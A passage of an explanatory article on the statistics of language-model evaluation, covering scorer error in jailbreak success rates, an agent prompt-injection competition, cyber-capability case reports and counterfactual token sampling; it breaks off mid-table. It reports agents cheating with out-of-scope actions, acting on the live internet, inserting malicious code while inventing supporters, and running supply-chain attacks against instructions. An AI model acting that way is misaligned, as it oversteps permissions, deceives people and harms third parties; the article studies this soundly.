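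The judge caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. The model gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge didn't give all five the same label. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only one of 643 such prompts, so a low error rate on one model doesn't guarantee a low one on another.

Larsen also calculated how often a single response misclassifies a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was about 7.5% across all temperatures, ranging from 1.3% at temperature 0 to 9.7% at temperature 1. He recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions.

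These figures take the most common label as the truth, which suits a question about typical behaviour but not one about security. If a model refuses a prompt 12 times and complies eight times, its majority label is "refuse", and the eight harmful answers count as errors. Under this standard, extra samples can make a dangerous prompt look safer. Suppose a model complies with a prompt 20% of the time and otherwise refuses:

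| Responses | Chance that the majority label is "refuse" | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 49% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% |
| 11 | 99% | 91% |

An evaluator who takes 11 samples and reports the majority label will nearly always call the prompt safe, even though the model will nearly always have complied at least once. Reporting the number of harmful answers instead would require no extra samples.

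Larsen analyzes the attacker's side separately. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied at least once. For these, the median number of queries an attacker should expect to need was two. He takes this as evidence that attackers can exploit even prompts that models usually refuse, but an expected two queries corresponds to a compliance rate of 50%, so in about half of the 454 combinations the model complied at least half the time. The calculation also misses most of the rare failures, because a prompt with a 1% compliance rate has an 82% chance of producing no compliance in 20 responses and is then left out.

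### When the scorer makes mistakes

Retrying gives the scorer more chances to be wrong, as well as giving the attacker more chances to be right. If a scorer labels 2% of harmless responses as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Even a very accurate scorer runs into trouble at large budgets:

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
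|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 64% | Nearly 100% |

The table assumes that the scorer's errors are independent. In practice, they probably cluster on certain requests, as successes do, and so accumulate more slowly. Even so, a scorer that seems accurate on single responses may be useless for judging the best of a thousand.

Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response each, none of the requests succeeded under any of three scorers. They then collected 100 responses to each request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models:

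| Scorer | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| LLM with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | About 42% |

The phrase list counts any response without a listed refusal as a success, including some incoherent text. The LLM scorer also required the answer to be specific and convincing. The choice of scorer matters even more for some jailbreaks. Of eight families of attacks, one had both the highest success rate under the phrase list (96.0%) and the lowest under the LLM scorer (2.7%). On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses selected for that attack just restated the request.

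At least half of the apparent jump from 0% to 100% is therefore doubtful, but the rest may be real. If the model complied with roughly 40% to 50% of the requests at least once, a single round of refusals made it look much safer than it was. The evidence for that range is limited because nobody had validated the LLM scorer for this purpose and the manual check relied on one person's judgement. Nguyen and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

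*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic scorers with human labels on a larger set of 6,642 responses, drawn from five kinds of attack on four open models. The scorers agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 times per request appeared to be the strongest of those tested, but was the weakest after a correction for false positives.

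Both results are based only on responses that another automatic scorer had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted the researchers' budget. The scorers would have been much more accurate on a sample that included those refusals. Near-chance accuracy on the flagged responses is still a serious problem, because these responses determine whether a repeated attack counts as a success.

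The correction multiplied the attack's success rate by the scorer's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This is reasonable if each request has one flagged response, but it lowers the rate too much if a request has several. With a precision of 30%, one flagged response has a 30% chance of being harmful. With five flagged responses and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

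*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects success rates for scorer errors, taking multiple responses into account. The corrected rates were significantly lower in some settings, but repeated sampling remained highly effective compared with single responses. False positives often affected repeated sampling less than the single-response baseline, because most runs produced several harmful responses. So scorer errors can inflate the benefit of retrying, but they don't account for all of it.

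Scorer errors can also create differences between models that are equally safe. For a single attempt, the measured success rate is

(true-positive rate × true success rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true success rate)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a scorer that is 80% accurate on each. If the scorer catches 90% of harmful responses from one model and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The scorer's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, so they recommend checking its errors separately for each model and each attack.

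### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents, hosted by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user.

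Participants could read an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The researchers divided each model's successes by all the attempts against it, including unsubmitted ones. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each of these rates is an average over thousands of different attacks, many of them early drafts, and not the chance that a given attack works on a given model. The rates would have been different if participants had tried other attacks. When the researchers later tested the same models on a fixed set of 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, the success rates changed to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

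The attempts weren't independent either. Participants could reuse a strategy that had worked, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on tool-using agents, which is about the width it would have if every attempt were independent. A new group of participants could easily produce a rate outside that interval.

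A success in the competition also does not show that an attack works reliably, because the judges scored each attack only once per model. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. This is expected when attacks are selected by a single success. Suppose 1,000 attacks have a 1% chance of working and ten have an 80% chance. Trying each once would produce about 18 successes, ten of them from the weak attacks, and only about 36% of the 18 would work again.

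Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of them, or 35%, which is seventy times its 0.5% success rate for individual attacks. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have produced at least one success, rather than 13. As in CAISI's experiment, some targets were probably much harder than others, although participants also spread their efforts unevenly.

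The comparison between models is more credible than the absolute rates. The organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the competition. Showing that attackers could hijack every model takes even less statistical evidence, since one genuine success per model is enough.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that red-teaming competitions are useful because real attackers keep adapting to their targets. In CAISI's earlier tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that hadn't been used during development. Repeating the old attack any number of times could not have measured the risk from the new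 one.

The competition's conditions also favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, they knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked providers to switch off the extra filters that often protect deployed systems. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn with the agent, and warn against treating them as measures of security in real deployments.

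## What case reports of rare successes establish

The first evidence that models can do something new often comes from a case report rather than a benchmark. Someone tries a model on a hard problem, gets a few successes in many runs and publishes an account. Such a report can prove that an ability exists while leaving the success rate very uncertain.

### Eight successes in a hundred runs

The security researcher Sean Heelan described a test of this kind in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025). He had found a bug by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The bug was a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. He wanted to know whether language models could find it too.

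Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code that contained the bug, told it to look for bugs of this type, and repeated the request 100 times. The model had no tools and worked only from the text of the code. He ran the same test on two Anthropic models, then gave o3 a prompt with about 12,000 lines. The table adds exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence intervals to his counts.

| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the known bug | 95% interval |
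|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 of 100 | 3.5% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

Heelan also reports that o3 found no bug in 66 of the first 100 runs, and that 28 reports were false alarms. With the eight successes, that makes 102. He may have counted two runs twice, perhaps because they described both the real bug and one that didn't exist, or he may have miscounted. The discrepancy hardly affects the success rate.

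If the success probability is 8%, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once. The interval for that probability is wide, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 19 to about 85.

The comparisons between models are also less certain than they look. Heelan concludes that o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark. But by Fisher's exact test, if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight successes against three in 21% of such comparisons (p = 0.21), so they may be equally good. Chance is a much less likely explanation for o3's lead over Sonnet 3.5 (p = 0.007). The drop from eight successes to one with the longer prompt is barely significant (p = 0.035).

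More runs would narrow these intervals, but the results would still apply to only one bug and one prompt. Heelan had told the models to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, and he says he hadn't run enough tests to know whether this helped.

### What the unknown bug proved

While reading the output from the longer prompt, Heelan found a report of a similar bug that he hadn't known about. The bug was real, and the kernel now has a fix for it. This shows that o3 could find an unknown bug in the Linux kernel. The useless reports from other runs don't change that, because a programmer can confirm the bug from the code without knowing anything about the model.

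Heelan doesn't say how many runs reported the new bug, so how often o3 could find it is unknown. In a summary published under the same title, Willison (2025) wrote that o3 found the new bug in one run out of 100, but Heelan reports that count for the known bug. Heelan also puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1:50, which would fit one report of each bug in 100 runs. Willison's figure may therefore be right, but no published count confirms it.

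A commenter on Heelan's post found the discovery unsurprising because the new bug was so similar to the one Heelan was testing for. The similarity does limit what the discovery shows, because Heelan had told o3 what type of bug to look for and had selected the code. The success proves that o3 could find this bug with that help, but not that it could have searched an unfamiliar program unaided.

In reply to the same commenter, Heelan compared using LLMs to fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing is useful even though most of the inputs do nothing, and similarly, a model can be useful even if 99% of its output is nonsense, as long as the nonsense is easy to filter out. Heelan filtered o3's reports by reading them himself, which wasn't easy. Some of the reports on the known bug contained the correct observation that an obvious fix, the one Heelan had proposed,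 wouldn't work, but he noticed this only when he reread them after reading about the new bug.

Heelan could have concluded little from a few failures, since a model with an 8% success rate fails ten times in a row 43% of the time. A model may also fail because of the test's limits. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI reports running GPT-5.5 on six long security tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

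Heelan's counts are now a poor guide to what the best models can do. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during an evaluation meant to test it on known ones. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without planting any bugs. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, including some in widely used software. However, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

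### Ten attempts at a network attack

AISI's tests of complete network attacks also began with a few successes in a small number of runs. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished it in six of ten.

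The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. The counts alone therefore don't show that the model improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version.

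AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the April version did not complete it at all. This improvement could also be due to chance, since the exact test gives p = 0.21 if the April version also had ten attempts. But the three successes did establish that Mythos Preview could finish Cooling Tower, which the earlier failures had left open. AISI had been careful about those failures, noting that the model got stuck on ordinary office systems and never properly faced the industrial ones that the simulation was designed to test.

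Partial scores make better use of a small number of attempts. In the April tests, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 finished in none of ten, which is weak evidence of a difference. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, while Opus, the next best model, completed 16. Counting steps also uses the information from the seven attempts that Mythos Preview didn't finish.

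A large enough difference between models is clear after only a few runs. In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, its difference from GPT-6 Astra would have been statistically significant (p = 0.013). The 95% intervals start at 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra. One other GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, and counting it as a failure would lower the 72% to 62%.

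These rates are for the network as AISI set it up, with a configuration error that let the models start further inside it than intended. The error could have helped in every run, so we can't tell from the perfect scores how the models would have done without it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the test also differed from a real attack because nobody was monitoring the network and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

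Security evaluators must also rule out cheating, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. In July 2026, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of its test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI manually reviews transcripts to keep cheating out of its published results. Such checks matter most when real successes are rare. If a model cheats in 12.6% of runs and reviewers miss one case in ten, about 1.3% of runs will be false successes. A model with a real success rate of 1% would then have more false successes than real ones.

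### How often agents exceed their instructions

A single verified case can also prove that a model is capable of harmful behaviour. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. *Incident Report* (2026) states that in ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to argue for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

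AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine runs must therefore have been runs of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how many of the runs each model made. If Mythos 5 had made all 122 runs at its observed rate, about 26 would have included such actions. AISI's summary doesn't break down the ten runs by network, so the effect of the task is harder to judge.

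Even the 21% figure is unreliable. Its 95% interval would be 10% to 36% if the runs had been independent, but they weren't, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although other agents misbehaved without this problem. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Its follow-up investigation in October, listed on its blog, examined why Mythos 5 acted as it did, which can't be determined from the counts.

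In September, AISI published rates for a related behaviour, completed supply-chain attacks, in a simulation with no connection to live systems. In these attacks, the agent goes outside the scope of its task and tampers with software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With those counts, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

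The design of the simulation may have affected these rates. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks when AISI gave it clearer instructions that limited the task to the listed local systems. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

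GPT-5.6 Sol has three published rates: 12.6% in July, 3% in the incident report and 6.3% in September. The first counts any attempt to cheat on a range of security tests, the second counts runs with unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and the third counts only completed attacks of one kind in a simulation. Because the rates count different things, they don't show that the model's behaviour improved and then got worse.

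### Selective reporting of successful runs

Accurate reports can be misleading as a group if people publish only their successes. Suppose 50 researchers each try a model ten times on a problem that it solves in 2% of runs. About nine of them will get at least one success. If only those nine publish, their reports will show an average success rate of about 11%, more than five times the true rate, even though each researcher counted correctly. If they also leave out their failed runs, readers won't be able to calculate a rate.

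Stopping at the first success has a similar effect. If the success probability is 8% and a researcher reports one success in however many runs it took, the reported rate will be 22% on average. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance. They can also stop once the estimate is precise or stable enough, as optstop, an open-source tool from AISI, does.

Heelan's report is more complete than most because he used batches of 100 runs and published the misses, the false alarms and the model that never succeeded. But it covers only one of the several ksmbd bugs he had available for testing the models, so readers can't tell whether o3's 8% success rate is typical of its performance on the others. Heelan also wrote the post because o3 had found a previously unknown bug, so that discovery can't be used to estimate how often similar searches find something new.

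Scoring can also introduce selection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 real-system challenges at least once. Like pass@k, this count helps find dangerous abilities but doesn't show how reliably Sol solved each challenge.

Incident rates are hard to estimate because it is hard to determine which runs to count. After its models reached real systems during security evaluations, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is less than one incident per two million runs, but most of those runs probably had little chance of producing one. All four incidents came from evaluations built by one partner, in which Claude was told that it was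 in a simulation without internet access but had access by mistake. Estimating the risk under those conditions would require dividing by the number of runs with the same fault.

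## Causal models that treat sampling as hidden noise

Incident counts show how often agents misbehave, but not whether a particular run would have gone differently under other conditions. Suppose an agent attacks a real system after reading a badly worded instruction, and its developers want to know whether clearer wording would have prevented the attack. They can rerun the task with clearer wording and measure how often attacks occur. But each rerun uses new random draws, so a run without an attack could be due to the wording or to chance. To find out what would have happened in the original run, they have to change the wording and reuse that run's random draws.

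### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. For an agent that sometimes gets a hint in its prompt, they are:

1. Observation. Among the runs on record, did those with a hint succeed more often? The answer can mislead, for example if someone added hints only to the hardest tasks.
2. Intervention. If an evaluator adds the hint to some prompts and leaves it out of others, how much does the success rate change? The difference is the average effect of the hint.
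3. Counterfactual. This run had the hint and succeeded. Would it have failed without it?

The third question requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determines each variable from its causes and unobserved noise. The noise is the only source of randomness. To answer a counterfactual question, a researcher infers the noise in the actual case, changes an equation or input, and recomputes everything that follows with the same noise.

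The noise in a language model's sampling comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the software can save it, whereas nobody can observe the noise that made one patient recover and another die.

### Generation as a set of equations

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently wrote token generation as a structural causal model. Both adapted a construction that Michael Oberst and David Sontag had used in reinforcement learning. Each step has three equations:

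D = model(text so far)

next token = the token with the largest value of log D + U

new text = text so far + next token

D is the list of probabilities that the model computes. U is the noise, with a separate value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. For each value, the software draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u), which gives a value from a Gumbel distribution. About 90% of these values lie between −1.1 and 3.0. The noise sometimes lifts an unlikely token above a likely one, exactly often enough that each token is chosen with the probability in D. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, no other distribution would reproduce the model's probabilities in this kind of equation.

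Suppose the noise values in the first section's example about the capital of Australia are 0.20 for Canberra, 1.10 for Sydney and 0.50 for Melbourne. The table shows the original run and replays with two altered prompts, using made-up probabilities.

| Prompt | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | log 0.60 + 0.20 = −0.31 | log 0.30 + 1.10 = −0.10 | log 0.10 + 0.50 = −1.80 | Sydney |
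| "The capital and largest city of Australia is" | log 0.30 + 0.20 = −1.00 | log 0.55 + 1.10 = 0.50 | log 0.15 + 0.50 = −1.40 | Sydney |
| "The purpose-built capital of Australia is" | log 0.80 + 0.20 = −0.02 | log 0.15 + 1.10 = −0.80 | log 0.05 + 0.50 = −2.50 | Canberra |

If the original run gave the wrong answer with this noise, adding "purpose-built" would have corrected it, but adding "and largest city" would not have.

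The second row illustrates counterfactual stability, the assumption that a sampled token stays sampled if its odds relative to the alternatives do not fall. Formally, suppose the model sampled token s under the probabilities D, and a change of input turns these into D′. If

D′(s) / D(s) ≥ D′(t) / D(t),

then the replay can't produce t instead. The proof for the Gumbel equation is short. The change of input adds log(D′/D) to each token's total. If s was ahead of t and gains at least as much as t does, s is still ahead.

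### Why the choice of sampler matters

The first section's sampler, which uses a single random draw between 0 and 1, gives the same probabilities as the Gumbel equation but isn't counterfactually stable. With the original prompt, "Sydney" covers 0.6 to 0.9, so a draw of 0.88 selects it. With "and largest city" in the prompt, "Sydney" covers 0.3 to 0.85, so the same draw selects "Melbourne", even though the probability of "Sydney" has nearly doubled.

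The two samplers therefore imply different counterfactuals. Suppose we know that a run produced "Sydney" but don't know what the noise was. The table gives the probability that the answer would still have been "Sydney" with a different prompt.

| Added words | New run | Replay, Gumbel sampler | Replay, line sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and largest city" | 55% | 100% | 83% |
| "purpose-built" | 15% | 50% | 33% |

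The 50% follows from stability. Adding "purpose-built" to the prompt raises the odds of "Canberra" against both "Sydney" and "Melbourne" and leaves the odds between those two unchanged, so no run can switch to "Sydney". The 15% of runs that produce "Sydney" with the new prompt must therefore all come from the 30% that produced it before.

Both samplers give the same rates of different answers for every prompt, so no experiment that measures only those rates could show which one a model uses. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that, in general, two causal models can make the same predictions about every intervention but different predictions about counterfactuals. They justify the Gumbel version partly by noting that psychologists and economists have long modelled choices as scores plus noise.

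This matters less if the software really uses the Gumbel equation and has saved the noise, because anyone with the model can then check the counterfactual by running the program. If the text came from an unknown sampler, the counterfactual depends on an assumption that can't be tested from the text. Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument by Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal that counterfactual stability isn't always appropriate and needs a justification specific to each application. Sander Beckers objects to assuming hidden noise at all, and the next section describes his alternative.

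Common sampling settings can also break stability. With top_k set to 2, a change of prompt may push the original token into third place, which excludes it. The replay must then choose another token, possibly one whose odds relative to the original did not improve.

### Replaying with saved noise

Saving every noise value would take a lot of memory, because a vocabulary can contain over 100,000 tokens. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the random generator's state at each step, which takes a few numbers, and recreate the noise when they need it. They can't just restart the generator from the original seed, because if a researcher edited the eighth token and had the model continue, the ninth token would get the noise meant for the first.

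In one test, Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra. Her name was then changed to Maeve in the first sentence, and the model regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence and the start of the one after stayed the same, but then the plot changed. Lyra loses her treasure and regrets her life, whereas Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. Because the noise was the same, the new name must have changed the probabilities enough to alter the ending. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

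They also replaced a random token in responses to 2,000 prompts, twice per response, and compared the continuations with the originals. For both models they tested, replays with the original noise were closer to the original text than continuations with new noise. Replays with the line sampler were also closer, but by less than replays with the Gumbel sampler.

A third experiment used replay to look for bias. Llama 3 8B invented census records for 114 people with an income, and the researchers then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. Men and women had equal median incomes in the original records, so comparing the two groups would have missed the effect. Generating many new records for each sex could also have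 revealed the average effect, but replay adds an estimate for each record and removes much of the noise.

### Inferring the noise from a finished text

If nobody saved the noise, a researcher can still work out which values were possible, because the observed token must have had the highest total. For each step, the algorithm of Ravfogel and colleagues does the following:

1. It draws a total for the observed token from the distribution that the winning total follows.
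2. For each of the other tokens, it draws a total from that token's own distribution, restricted to values below the winner's.
3. It subtracts log D from every total, which leaves a set of noise values that would have produced the observed text.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so this method gives a distribution of counterfactuals instead of a single one. This is why the Gumbel column in the second table has a 50% entry, while replaying with known noise gave a definite answer.

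The researchers used the algorithm to find side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, to change the stored location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They then estimated how 500 unrelated texts, each begun with the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence, would have read if the edited model had written them. The texts changed by about 10% to 15% on average, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one version into the other, although an edit that affected only the one fact should have left nearly all of them the same. Other techniques, such as training the model to follow instructions, changed the texts more.

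These percentages overstate how much the edit changed the model's probabilities, because one different token can alter the rest of a text. The edit also did not reliably move the Louvre to Rome. Of 75 texts that originally placed it in Paris, only about 55% placed it in Rome when replayed.

### Running two models on the same noise

Evaluators can use the same idea to compare models by holding the prompt and the noise fixed and changing only the model. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, call this coupled generation. Suppose an evaluator unknowingly compares two copies of the same model. With independent sampling, the copies will score differently on some questions, and the evaluator may need many runs to establish that they are equally good. With shared noise, the copies always give the same answers.

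Wang objected to shared seeds, as mentioned in the first section, because the same random number corresponds to different tokens in different models. Gumbel noise reduces this problem because each value belongs to a particular token, so noise that favours "Sydney" in one model also favours it in the other.

Sharing noise can't change either model's expected score. Each model still receives noise from the right distribution, and only the pairing of their outputs changes. But the pairing does affect the variance. Let A and B be two models' scores on one question with shared noise. If the second model has its own noise instead, the scores are independent and the variance of their difference is

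variance of A + variance of B.

With shared noise, it is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Therefore,

independent variance = coupled variance + 2 × covariance of A and B.

Coupling helps if the covariance is positive, meaning noise that helps one model tends to help the other. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the models get it right with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. By counterfactual stability, any noise that gives the weaker model the right answer also gives it to the stronger one. Both are then right 50% of the time, only the stronger model is right 10% of the time, and both are wrong otherwise. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 with independent noise and 0.49 − 0.4 = 0.09 with shared noise, so coupling reduces the number of runs needed by 82%.

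Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the identity for questions drawn at random, but it is exact only if the covariance is calculated for each question and then averaged. Two models that always solve the same half of a test and fail the rest have a covariance of 0.25 across the whole test, yet sharing noise can't help because neither model's result on any question varies. The paper's later proofs use the per-question covariance and show that coupling always helps on questions with two one-token answers, and that it helps on questions with more one-token answers if the models are similar enough. But in these cases token probabilities can replace sampling, as the researchers point out for the two-answer case. The practical value of coupling therefore depends on how well it works for longer answers.

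### How many runs coupling saves

The researchers tested models from three families on multiple-choice questions, school maths problems and the HumanEval programming test, with ten seeds per question. On computer science questions, coupling reduced by 40% the number of samples needed to estimate the difference in score between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to within about 3.4 percentage points. The saving reached 75% for the most similar pairs, which included a model and its quantised copies, which store the same weights with fewer digits to save memory. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling made almost no difference.

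Among eight models in Alibaba's Qwen family, coupling reduced the number of samples needed by at least 10% for about 40% of model pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on the maths problems and 32% on HumanEval.

Only HumanEval required long answers, since the researchers told the models to answer the maths problems with a single number. Its lower percentage may reflect a general weakness of coupling, which is that once two models have written different text, the noise for the fortieth token applies to different sentences and no longer affects both models similarly. Agents, whose runs contain thousands of tokens, would probably benefit even less, though the researchers didn't test any.

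Coupling also requires the models to have the same vocabulary, which usually limits the method to models from one family. In principle, evaluators could convert models with different vocabularies into models that choose one character at a time, but the known methods are approximate. Evaluators also need the token probabilities and control of the sampler, which many hosted models don't offer. In a suitable implementation, using the same seed is enough to share the noise, provided that the server's rounding doesn't undo it. The method is therefore most useful to developers who want to know whether a small change has improved their own model.

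### When coupling changes a ranking

Many leaderboards compare models by asking a judge which of two responses is better. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared six Llama models this way, using 500 questions, ten seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. They ranked the models by average win rate, the share of comparisons that a model won outright.

| Model | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|
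| Llama 8B | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| 8-bit copy | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| First 4-bit copy | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Second 4-bit copy | 33.1% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3B | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Llama 1B | 16.6% | 16.5% |

Win rates fell with coupling, at least partly because similar models gave equally good responses more often. The original model and its 8-bit copy, for example, had 24% more ties. They shared first place with independent sampling, but with coupling the original ranked first alone.

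That result is less certain than it looks. The paper gives each win rate a margin of about ±0.2 points, but 25,000 comparisons per model (five opponents, 500 questions and ten seeds) would normally give a margin nearer ±0.6 points, even if every comparison were independent. The researchers suggest that the coupled rankings may be more intuitive, but this doesn't hold for the other two families, where coupling moved an 8-bit copy of a Qwen model and two compressed copies of a Mistral model ahead of the originals. Compression discards information, so one wouldn't expect it to improve a model.

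The paper also shows mathematically that the two methods can rank models differently even with unlimited data. In its example, three models answer two equally common prompts, and each prompt has one better and one worse response. Model 1 gives the better response with probability 0.4 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. The probabilities are 0.48 and 0.9 for model 2, and 0.5 and 0.89 for model 3.

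If two models give the better response with probabilities p and q, the first wins with probability p(1 − q) under independent sampling. Under coupled sampling, it wins with probability p − q if p > q and never wins otherwise. Averaging over both prompts and both opponents gives the win rates in the table. The same formulas give the losses and the last column.

| Model | Average success | Independent: wins | Independent: losses | Coupled: wins | Coupled: losses | Wins minus losses, both methods |
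|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 15.45% | 14.70% | 5.25% | 4.50% | +0.75 |
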